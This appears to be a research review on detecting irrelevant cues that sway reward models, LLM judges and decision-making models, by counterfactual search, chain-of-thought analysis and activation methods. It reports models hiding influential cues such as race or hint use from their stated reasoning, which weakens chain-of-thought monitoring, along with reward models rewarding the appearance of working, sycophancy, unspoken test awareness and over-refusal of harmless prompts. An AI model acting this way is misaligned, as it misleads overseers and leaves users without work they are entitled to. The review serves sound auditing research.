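| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after preference training |
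|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX Llama 3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 31.8–33.0% | 44.4–48.4% |
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 38.0–41.4% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 35.9–39.9% | 42.9–45.3% |

Preference training helped in all nine combinations. Repeating it with three random seeds in one of them gave similar results (42.9%, 44.5% and 44.1%). But in every combination, more than half of the explanations still failed.

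The test is also lenient, because it counts any change in the right direction, however small. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the features would pass. Meaningless features could pass less often than that, since an edit that leaves the score unchanged counts as a failure. The researchers did not measure how often such features pass, so it is hard to say how much better than chance 38 to 48% is.

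Poor editing probably explains only some of the failures. The rewriter first finds the phrases that express the feature, then edits around them. GPT-5-mini rated these edits an average of 9.60 out of 10 for adding a feature and 9.32 for removing one.

Many of the failed explanations do describe a real difference between the answers. In another test, a judge had to pick which of the two answers a feature favoured, without seeing their scores. For the Qwen3 4B explainer and the FsfairX reward model, the judge picked the higher-scoring answer 91.6% of the time, yet only 48.4% of the features passed the two-way test. An explanation can thus accurately describe the higher-scoring answer without giving the reason for its score.

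One explanation that passed involved a prompt asking for the value of v in 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. RM-Mistral gave 4.81 to an answer that worked through the steps and arrived at 24, and 2.39 to one that only stated 4. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.59. Both answers were wrong, so the reward model was rewarding the appearance of working.

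#### Six candidate biases

To look for biases, the researchers ran the explainer on 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral. They kept a feature only if it passed the two-way test and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining features into six candidates. The examples all vary the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy":

| Candidate bias | Example of the change |
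|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the same point in other words |
| Polished style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Repeating the user's context | Begins by restating the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Broadening the scope | Mentions related measures that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive wording | "You should expect" instead of "You can expect" |
| Precise uncertainty | Adds a confidence of "roughly 80–90%" |

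The six candidates are best treated as hypotheses. Using human preferences avoids the need for an LLM judge, but a disagreement on a single pair is weak evidence about any one feature. A person may have rejected an answer because of a factual error while liking its polished style. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the researchers don't report the average effect of each candidate on new prompts. Assertive wording and precise uncertainty are also nearly opposite features. A reward model could favour each in different answers, but 50 pairs are too few to establish that.

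#### Training the biases away

The researchers then repeated the discovery step for each of the three reward models and used the discovered biases to retrain them. As in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o added the biases to answers that people had already rejected. This produced between 528 and 811 usable pairs per reward model, which the researchers mixed with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

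Each cell gives accuracy for the original model, the copy trained on ordinary pairs and the copy trained on the mixture. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial cues, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX Llama 3 | 70.2 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 62.6 → 65.1 → 70.4 | 58.6 → 59.4 → 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 76.2 → 78.7 | 69.0 → 70.1 → 74.5 | 63.5 → 61.6 → 62.2 |
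| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 76.9 → 77.6 → 78.0 | 75.8 → 76.4 → 76.6 | 70.7 → 71.5 → 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone produced between 60% and 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs added 3.1 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. On JudgeBiasBench they added 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points respectively. The gains for the first two models look useful, but those for Skywork, initially the strongest, are too small to mean much. Some kinds of error also became more common. For example, Skywork's accuracy on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

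These results show that training against a list of biases can help, but they don't show that the explainer was needed to write the list. Padding and confident wording were already well-known biases, and JudgeBiasBench tests only known ones. The researchers could have checked this by repeating the retraining with a list of familiar biases, or with GPT-4o's untested guesses. If either had worked as well, the search would have added little to the improvement.

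## Can a search find cues that a model's stated reasoning leaves out?

A reward model returns only a score, but many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they decide. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch planned misbehavior before it happens. The chain of thought is also a natural place to look for irrelevant cues, because a model that rejects a loan application over the applicant's religion might mention religion in its reasoning.

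This check fails when a cue is unverbalized, meaning that it changes the decision but isn't among the model's stated reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early example, in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked an answer favoured by a reordering of the options. Their reasoning never mentioned the order and included detailed justifications for wrong answers.

To detect a cue that a model's stated reasoning leaves out, researchers have to change the cue and check whether the model's decision changes, so they need to know which cue to change. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that searches for these unverbalized cues without being given a list of cues to test.

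### A definition in two parts

The program tests yes/no decisions, such as whether to interview a job applicant. A counterfactual pair "flips" if the model says yes to one version and no to the other. Arcuschin and colleagues call a cue an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- Significantly more pairs flip in one direction than in the other, by McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction.
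- The model cites the cue as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

Suppose adding a cue flips 60 pairs to yes and 20 to no. This imbalance is easily significant, so the cue qualifies if the model cites it in at most 24 of the 80 pairs. Repeating the cue while summarising the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does. "Bias" here means only a systematic effect, and users of the program have to judge whether the cue is irrelevant.

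### From thirty inputs to a tested cue

The search goes through these steps:

1. The program sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs and proposes attributes that might sway "a malicious or biased human". It doesn't see any decisions by the model under test. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each attribute.
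3. GPT-4.1-mini follows the instructions to make pairs, and GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per attribute. The program keeps an attribute only if at least 75% of its pairs seem to change nothing else that matters.
4. The model under test decides on the original inputs. If it cites an attribute in more than 30% of its responses, the program drops that attribute.
5. The program tests the remaining attributes on 200 pairs, then on more pairs in each later stage. After each stage it drops any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

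Because o3 isn't given the decisions, it can't tailor its proposals to chance patterns in them. But the program also never uses results to suggest new attributes, so any cue missing from o3's proposals goes untested. Wang and colleagues' search did use results this way when it moved from typos to triple spaces.

The quality check in step 3 also limits what the search can find. In the hiring task, it removed 65% of the attributes, including résumé length. GPT-4.1-mini had shortened résumés by deleting achievements, so there was a good reason to prefer the longer versions.

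### When to stop testing

Checking the results after every stage gives a cue with no effect several chances to look significant. The program therefore uses a rule from clinical trials, the O'Brien-Fleming rule, which demands much stronger evidence early on:

p-value needed = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the fraction of the data used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the critical value for a single test at the end. With 100 cues, z is 3.48. To count as established, a cue needs a p-value below about 0.0000009 halfway through the data, or below 0.0005 at the end.

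The other rule drops cues that have almost no chance of reaching significance. Once 25 pairs have flipped, the program simulates the rest of the test many times, assuming the effect stays the same size. If fewer than 1% of the simulations reach significance, testing stops. In one hiring test, résumés that listed the applicant's pronouns had an acceptance rate of 27.5%, against 29.1% for those that didn't. The uncorrected p-value was 0.059, but the simulated chance of meeting the much stricter corrected threshold was zero.

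The two rules together saved about a third of the cost of testing every cue on every input.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The inputs were 1,336 résumés with job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The search reported 52 effects, averaging 3.4 percentage points:

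| Task | Cue | Version favoured | Models affected | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Gender | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Race or ethnicity | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish | Fluent speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Gender | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Race or ethnicity | Minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religion | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | English | Text without errors | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
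| Loans | Tone | Formal | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Gender | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Race or ethnicity | Minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The edits for gender and race mostly changed names and pronouns. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial effect favoured the minority group. The search tested both "favours male" and "favours female" as attributes, and women were favoured in both cases. This makes it less likely that the rewriter caused the gender result by writing the version with the attribute slightly better. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may overcorrect for discrimination, though they did not test this.

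The models cited most of the cues that changed their decisions. Of the 99 attributes that significantly affected QwQ-32B's loan decisions, the program dropped 96 because the model cited them. Cited cues could also have much larger effects than uncited ones. Moving a job applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and the models always discussed it. English proficiency, an unverbalized cue in loan decisions, had an effect of 21.5 points in hiring, but there the model cited it in 79% of its responses.

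### Religion, and flips that happen by chance

In the paper's main example, Claude Sonnet 4 considers two loan applications from "Miguel Garcia" that differ in one sentence about his religion. It rejects one, citing his debts relative to his income, but approves the other, reasoning that his creditworthiness outweighs the same debts. Neither response mentions religion. Across all the loan applications, where minority religions had the 3.7-point advantage mentioned earlier, Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs in which its decision flipped.

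A single flipped pair is weak evidence, however. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and gave one response to each version, so some decisions would have flipped without any edit. In another finding, Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted women 4.3 points more often over 1,290 university applications, with a p-value of 0.00012. McNemar's formula implies that about 208 pairs flipped, roughly 132 in favour of the woman and 76 in favour of the man. If chance flips split evenly, gender caused about 56 of these flips and chance caused the other 152.

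This is a problem for the 30% rule, because there is no reason for a model to cite gender when gender didn't affect the decision. Gemini cited it in 10.9% of the flipped pairs, or about 23. If all of those were among the 56, Gemini cited gender in about 40% of the cases where it mattered. The rule would have allowed 62 citations, so a model that cited gender in all 56 cases could still have passed.

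Other findings are much better supported. Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often over 1,490 loan applications. The same calculation gives about 150 flips, 120 of them in favour of the minority applicant. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flips, or two or three pairs. In one application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude raised possible fraud when the applicant was listed as "Caucasian" but called the income strong when he was listed as "African American".

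### Spanish and formality

An audit for discrimination might not think to test fluency in Spanish. The search found that it raised QwQ-32B's acceptance rate by 4.0 points for a software job that didn't ask for it. To see whether any language would do, Arcuschin and colleagues tried four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs each:

| Language added | Range of effects (points) |
|---|---|
| Spanish | +3.5 to +5.0 |
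| Mandarin | 0.0 to +5.5 |
| French | −0.5 to +2.0 |
| German | −2.5 to +1.0 |

They see this as a sign that the models respond partly to the ethnicity that Spanish suggests, not only to the skill. But none of these effects passed the full corrected test, and Spanish may simply be more useful than French or German to an American employer.

The comparison does help to rule out another explanation, that any addition to a résumé makes it look better. This was a real possibility. In a separate experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues generated new edits three times for nine hiring attributes and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. Four of the attributes had been among the reported biases and five had not. The four had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the others, such as a professional email address and willingness to relocate, averaged 2.0. (The reported biases came partly from other models, so the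 two groups need not differ on this one.)

Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 points more often when the application had a formal tone, and cited the tone in 2.4% of the flipped pairs. In the published example, however, the rewriter changed the purpose of the holiday as well as the tone. The casual applicant wants to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants to take the family. Formality also had no significant effect on hiring decisions.

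### Reruns of earlier studies

Arcuschin and colleagues also took attributes from four earlier bias studies and tested them in decision tasks. With the categories of Demidova and colleagues (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo showed six significant effects in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. A test based on Hemmatian and colleagues' (2023) study of anti-Muslim bias produced seven significant effects, five of them unverbalized. The demographic categories of Arif and colleagues (2024) had no significant effect on Gemma 2 9B, though the original study found biases in debates and career advice. In the test based on Motoki and colleagues (2024), asking a model to impersonate a Republican changed its agreement with statements 1.6 to 3 times as much as asking it to impersonate a Democrat.

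The reruns used different tasks, so a missing effect doesn't refute the earlier study. They also started with lists that other researchers had written, so they tested the program's measurements but not its ability to find new cues.

### How firm are the results?

Of the 52 effects, 17 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, but many of these intervals would probably exclude zero if they were calculated with the right formula. The formula used is meant for two separate groups of applicants, and here each applicant appears in both. For Gemini's preference for women in admissions, the published interval runs from 1.0 to 7.6 points, while one based on the flipped pairs would run from about 2.1 to 6.5.

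The sizes of the effects are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because their strict test misses borderline cases. Those missed cases are a reason to expect more effects than they report, but not larger ones. Effects that pass a strict test tend to be ones whose measured size was inflated by chance, and stopping early on strong results adds to the inflation.

Small differences in how the program defined an attribute also changed the results. The hiring attributes include "Favors Male – Gender", "Favors male – gender" and "Favors Male – gender". Claude Sonnet 4 favored women by 2.8 points on the first and 5.1 on the second, while the program dropped the third because Claude cited gender too often. Some edits changed pronouns, some changed first names, and some added phrases such as "male Director". A model is more likely to comment on an odd phrase like that, so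 whether it mentions gender can depend on the edit. The broad findings were more consistent. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the search found a gender effect every time and a preference for ethnic minorities twice, and it never found opposite effects.

The 30% threshold is also a choice, and it isn't clear how much a different one would change the list of reported effects. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that the threshold matters little because most citation rates are very high or very low. Of 1,185 combinations of attribute and model, only 8.2% had rates between 20% and 40%. That is still about 97 combinations, nearly twice the number of reported effects, though many of them would presumably fail the significance test.

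The results also depend on what counts as citing a cue. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) doesn't count a mention that serves only as a final check on an answer the model has already reached. Arcuschin and colleagues count even a dismissal, such as Grok 4.1 Fast's remark that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, such a remark would mislead a reader more than silence would, yet the program would discard the case as verbalized.

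Deciding whether a response cites a cue is error-prone. GPT-5-mini made these decisions and agreed with human annotators on 84% of 100 samples, tending to report citations where the annotators found none. Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases by telling Gemma 3 27B to decide by a given attribute and not mention it. The search found 34 of these 40 biases and missed the other six because GPT-5-mini mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a citation. The planted biases were far stronger than the natural ones, since Gemma was instructed to always approve or reject.

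### Do newer models admit what swayed them?

All seven models date from 2025, and none of the three tasks involves refusals or sycophancy. Studies from 2026 include newer models and come closer to testing sycophancy, but they use cues that researchers chose by hand.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with hints towards particular answers. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it at rates from 39.7% (Seed 1.6 Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale). The average for sycophancy hints was 53.9%. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Comparisons between studies are rough, though, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

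The acknowledgment rate also depends on whether one reads the reasoning or the final answer. In a keyword count, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword can appear without any admission that the hint influenced the answer, but a user who sees only the final answer would miss many mentions of the hint.

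Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied answers that match a user's politics or other preferences. They gave 15 open models the preference either as a summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, and put it either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. Their main measure is

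unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those where the reasoning states a decision to follow it)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference or got it from a tool than when it was stated in the message. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce unverbalized adoption.

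Some of these answers may match the preference by coincidence. Each scenario appears with each of two opposite preferences, so a model that ignored them and took a side would still match one. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue.

The most recent models do not always mention a simple cue that they followed. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on science questions that each model could answer correctly. As a simple hint, they placed a wrong answer in the text around the question. All eleven models chose that answer more often with the hint than without it. The rate at which models chose it without mentioning the hint was 3 percentage points above the no-hint rate in two open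 models and 38 points above it in GPT-5.5.

Complex hints required a calculation to work out which answer they pointed to. Most models rarely chose that answer without acknowledging the hint, and did so about as often as they chose it when given no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often but almost always acknowledged them. These results fit the theory that a model has to write down a calculation too hard to do silently, though some models may have failed to decode the hint or not used it. Names, pronouns and tone need no calculation, so the better results for complex hints offer little reassurance about the cues that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

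## Can a model's internal activations reveal the cues it relies on?

A cue that influences a model's decision must affect the computation that produces it, even if the model's written reasoning leaves the cue out. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text at each layer. Fein and colleagues edited such activations in reward models. A direction is a particular pattern of change across these numbers. If a cue always moves the activations in much the same direction, it may be detectable in them.

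### Why explanations missed unsuspected cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give a reason for caution in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag pasted onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time. This happened less than 10% of the time in the normal models they used for comparison.

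They then tried three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies. Training point ranking lists the training examples that influenced the prediction most. None of them reliably exposed a cue that the investigator didn't already suspect. An explanation can't highlight the tag in an image that lacks it, so explanations of such images give little warning. Feature attribution also flagged planted cues in models that did not rely on them.

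In a study, 200 participants used explanations to decide whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. No type of explanation helped participants who had not heard about possible spurious cues. Among those who had heard about them, only concept activation helped, and only when the cues were visible.

These results come from image models and older methods. A newer method can avoid the problem only by testing cues that nobody suspects or by generating candidate cues itself.

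### Scoring 71,583 words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took the first approach and tested a whole vocabulary. They started by measuring behaviour in eight open models, where adding one alarming word to the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. The added word had nothing to do with the request. The 130 prompts came from a dataset of harmful requests that all eight models had answered at least some of the time, so refusing one isn't necessarily a mistake.

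To see what such words do to the activations, they crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had an alarming word and a neutral one of matching length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added every word to every prompt and recorded the activations just before the model's reply. For prompt p and word pair w, they calculated

D(p, w) = activations with the alarming word − activations with the neutral word

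The subtraction removes whatever the two texts have in common, including the effect of adding a word at all. They then split each difference into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average of all the differences, A(p) is the average for prompt p minus μ, B(w) is the average for word pair w minus μ, and I(p, w) is the remainder. Suppose each difference were a single number, and two word pairs gave 3 and 5 on one prompt and 1 and 3 on another. Then μ is 3, A is +1 and −1 for the two prompts, B is −1 and +1 for the two word pairs, and I is zero in all four cases.

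In Qwen3.5-4B, the model studied most closely, the shared part μ made up 30% of the total squared size, and the part specific to each word pair made up 15%. Different alarming words therefore shift the activations in a similar direction. The main exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also affected refusals the least.

Zhang and colleagues then tested this shared direction on held-out prompts and words. The alarming word moved the activations along this direction in 95% of the new combinations. The size of the movement correlated at 0.65 with the change in refusals, after adjusting for the average effect of each prompt and word.

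#### Writing along the direction

This correlation doesn't show that the direction affects refusals, so the next test was to add 1.5 times μ to the activations without changing the text. Refusals rose in all eight models, by between 4 points (Llama 3.2 3B) and 39 points (Qwen3.5-2B), and adding half as much always had a smaller effect. Adding random vectors of the same length changed refusals by at most 2 points. In a separate test on 256 harmless prompts, adding half of μ raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusals by 5.8 points.

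#### The scan

Once the direction is known, one can score a word without generating a single response. Zhang and colleagues added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and calculated

score of a word = average of [ (h₁ − h₀) · u ] / s

where h₁ and h₀ are the activations with and without the word, u is μ rescaled to length one, and s is the standard deviation of h · u across a large set of harmless prompts. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the highest scores. Words for weapons and hacking also scored high, but not as high.

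To check whether the scores predict behaviour, the researchers took 40 words from across the ranking and added them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Half of these prompts were harmless. The scores correlated at 0.92 with the changes in Qwen3.5-4B's refusals. For the other seven models, each with its own direction and ranking, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. Words from the top 1% led to refusal rates 32 to 71 percentage points higher than words from the bottom 1%.

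These are strong results, but the correlations would probably be lower for 40 random words. The test deliberately included words from both extremes, and most words have scores close to zero. (It also included 16 words on which two rankings disagreed, which made it harder.)

The ranking depends heavily on the prompts used for the scan. When Zhang and colleagues repeated it with 40 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the old one. It also predicted the effects of the 40 test words less well (0.55). "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high in the new ranking but left refusals unchanged. A scan of activations, like the image explanations, can therefore produce false positives that only a test of behaviour can detect.

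The top ten words in the new ranking raised refusals of 20 harmless prompts by an average of 37 points compared with neutral words. None of the ten was on the researchers' list of 99 alarming words, which was compiled from published categories of harm, so the scan found strong cues that the list had missed. However, in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A sexual term at the end of a request could plausibly mean that the user wants something sexual, so some of these refusals may be misreadings rather than reactions to a word known to be irrelevant.

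#### When a synonym changes the request

A word that belongs in the request is a better test of over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing a word with little influence on the activations changed refusals by at most 2 points.

But an alarming word often has no exact harmless synonym. GPT-6 Luna judged only 61% of the edited prompts to be the same request as the original, and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 79% to be. For the control edits, the figures were 81 to 86% for Luna and 95 to 97% for Haiku. On the edits that both accepted, the fall was 2 to 16 points. Wording clearly matters, but some of the larger effect probably came from changing what the user was asking for. The wording of harmful requests also affects refusals, so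 part of the models' current safety behaviour depends on surface features.

### Directions inside a judge

The same approach works on LLM judges. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10, with and without seven cues chosen in advance. The cues included the supposed author, other reviewers' opinions, citations and a claim of careful revision. Unfavourable versions of the cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge, while favourable ones usually had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B gave scores 1.56 points lower when told that most reviewers had disliked an answer. That drop might be justified if reviewers' opinions count as evidence, but the model also gave lower scores when told that most had liked the answer, which is harder to justify.

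Researchers estimated an activation direction for each cue in three open judge models, using pairs of answers with and without the cue whose scores differed by at least two points. For three cues that lower scores, adding the direction to the activations for an unedited answer reproduced the lower score, and subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect.

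It is less clear that each direction represents its own cue. When Xu and colleagues replaced one cue's direction with another's, the substitute still had 40 to 50% of the effect. They see this as evidence against a single direction that lowers scores. But the directions may still share a component that lowers scores, especially since the researchers calculated them only from pairs with large changes in score.

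They also used the directions to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, the predictor had an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random case where the score fell by that much above a random case where it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. A language model given only the text had an AUC of 0.63, though it had no training examples for the task. A more complex predictor did better on benchmarks used in training (0.93) but worse on the new ones (0.75).

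The experiment used new benchmarks but the same seven cues. It therefore doesn't show that the directions would reveal a new cue, which is the evidence needed to answer the 2022 critique.

### Features found without a list

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of cues. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a list of numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features:

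z = TopK( W₁(x − b) )

rebuilt x = W₂z + b

Here x is the original list, z holds the strength of each feature, and TopK sets all but the K strongest features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to x. A language model then reads texts in which a feature is strong and names the feature.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied this to seven preference datasets. They didn't use a reward model's activations. Their x was the difference between two responses' embeddings, lists of numbers that another model produces to represent a text's meaning. Each dataset got 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. GPT-5 named each feature from five pairs, and GPT-5-mini checked the name against 300 others. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a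 response's chance of being preferred, adjusting for length:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Few people would have thought to check for a bias against sustainability. Political dislike doesn't seem to explain the effect, since 75% of the people who made the choices placed themselves in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that responses had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A reward model could learn to penalise the topic even where it matters, though they didn't test this.

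The features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they missed some of what the reward model could use. The effects are also only correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. Their best evidence that a feature in the data can shape a reward model comes from LMArena, where users often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Reversing the labels on 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no significant loss on other questions.

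Researchers can also build the autoencoder into the reward model itself. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model called SARM, whose final layer applies weights to feature strengths instead of ordinary activations. This shows exactly how much each feature contributes to a score, and changing a feature's weight affects only responses in which that feature is active. But the version built on Llama 3 8B has about 65,000 features and uses up to 192 at once, so a full explanation of one score can be long. It is also uncertain what the features represent. GPT-4o described one as covering scientific calculations, programming and "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", which could apply to very different texts. SARM explains only its own scores, so it can't show why an existing reward model such as Skywork's favours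 triple spaces.

Even when a feature has a clear name, it can be hard to tell whether it is an irrelevant cue. *SparseRM* (2025) lists features of Gemma 2 9B that help to identify truthful answers. One, "WRONG, untrue remarks", sounds relevant. Another, "Concluding or summarizing statements", could be a shortcut, or it could tend to appear in answers that state their conclusion clearly.

### What Anthropic's tools can and can't do

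Some newer tools turn activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without saying so. Investigators don't need to name a cue in advance, because an unexpected one may appear in the description.

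The training rewards rebuilding the activations accurately, not describing them truthfully, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. The descriptions can include traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the text implies them, which shows that the information is present but not that it changes a decision.

The strongest evidence that these tools can find unsuspected problems comes from an automated test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents given the descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons, the units that make up part of each layer, also help an auditor find hidden behaviours. But a behaviour deliberately trained into a model may be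 easier to find than a natural bias of three or four percentage points.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

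Lindsey also gives a reason to keep improving the tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future.

### Activations or black-box search?

Black-box search, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, works on any model that answers queries. Reading activations requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't do it with most commercial models. Zhang and colleagues' largest model had 27 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues could examine activations in only three of their seven judges. An open model's ranking of words could still suggest which ones to try on a closed model. Seven other models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's, and 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

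With access to the weights, testing each additional cue takes little compute. The word scan took about 3.4 million short readings of the activations. Testing the same combinations of words and prompts by behaviour, with ten responses each, would have taken about 34 million full responses. The preparation can take a lot of compute, though. SARM's autoencoder alone needed about a billion tokens of text.

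Neither approach can find every cue. The scan tested nearly every common English word, including ones that a language model might never propose, but only as single words at the end of a prompt, so it could not have found a phrase such as "Can you help me". The direction could score phrases, but because it comes from alarming words, it might miss cues that cause refusals in some other way. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. A black-box search can find a phrase, a tone or a layout, but only one that the proposer suggests and a rewriter can edit cleanly.

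A black-box search also starts with a cue stated in words, which a person can read and a rewriter can act on. Activations are numbers, so unless the candidates are already words, as in the scan, someone has to guess what the numbers mean. A wrong guess can lead to a test of the wrong cue, and if that test finds no effect, the cue the model actually uses may go unnoticed.

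## How could the same search be run on refusals and sycophancy?

Some programs already look for over-refusal and sycophancy without a fixed set of test prompts. Most collect examples of bad behaviour. A few also point to a phrase or attribute that might be responsible, but they don't compare its effect with that of a neutral edit.

### Searches for over-refusal

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFuzz*, use fuzzing, a method from software testing that feeds a program altered inputs until one of them makes it fail. ORFuzz starts with harmless prompts that models have refused. A language model shortens them, rephrases them, moves them to a new setting or adds sensitive words, and the program favours the kinds of alteration that have worked best so far. Each new prompt earns a reward:

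reward = (chance of a safety refusal − chance that the prompt is harmful + 1) / 2

If the first chance is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, the prompt scores 0.9. On average, about 7% of the prompts that ORFuzz generated were over-refusals, more than double the rate of the other generators tested. The final set has 1,855 prompts, with an average over-refusal rate of 64% across ten models. The set doesn't identify which feature of each prompt caused the refusal.

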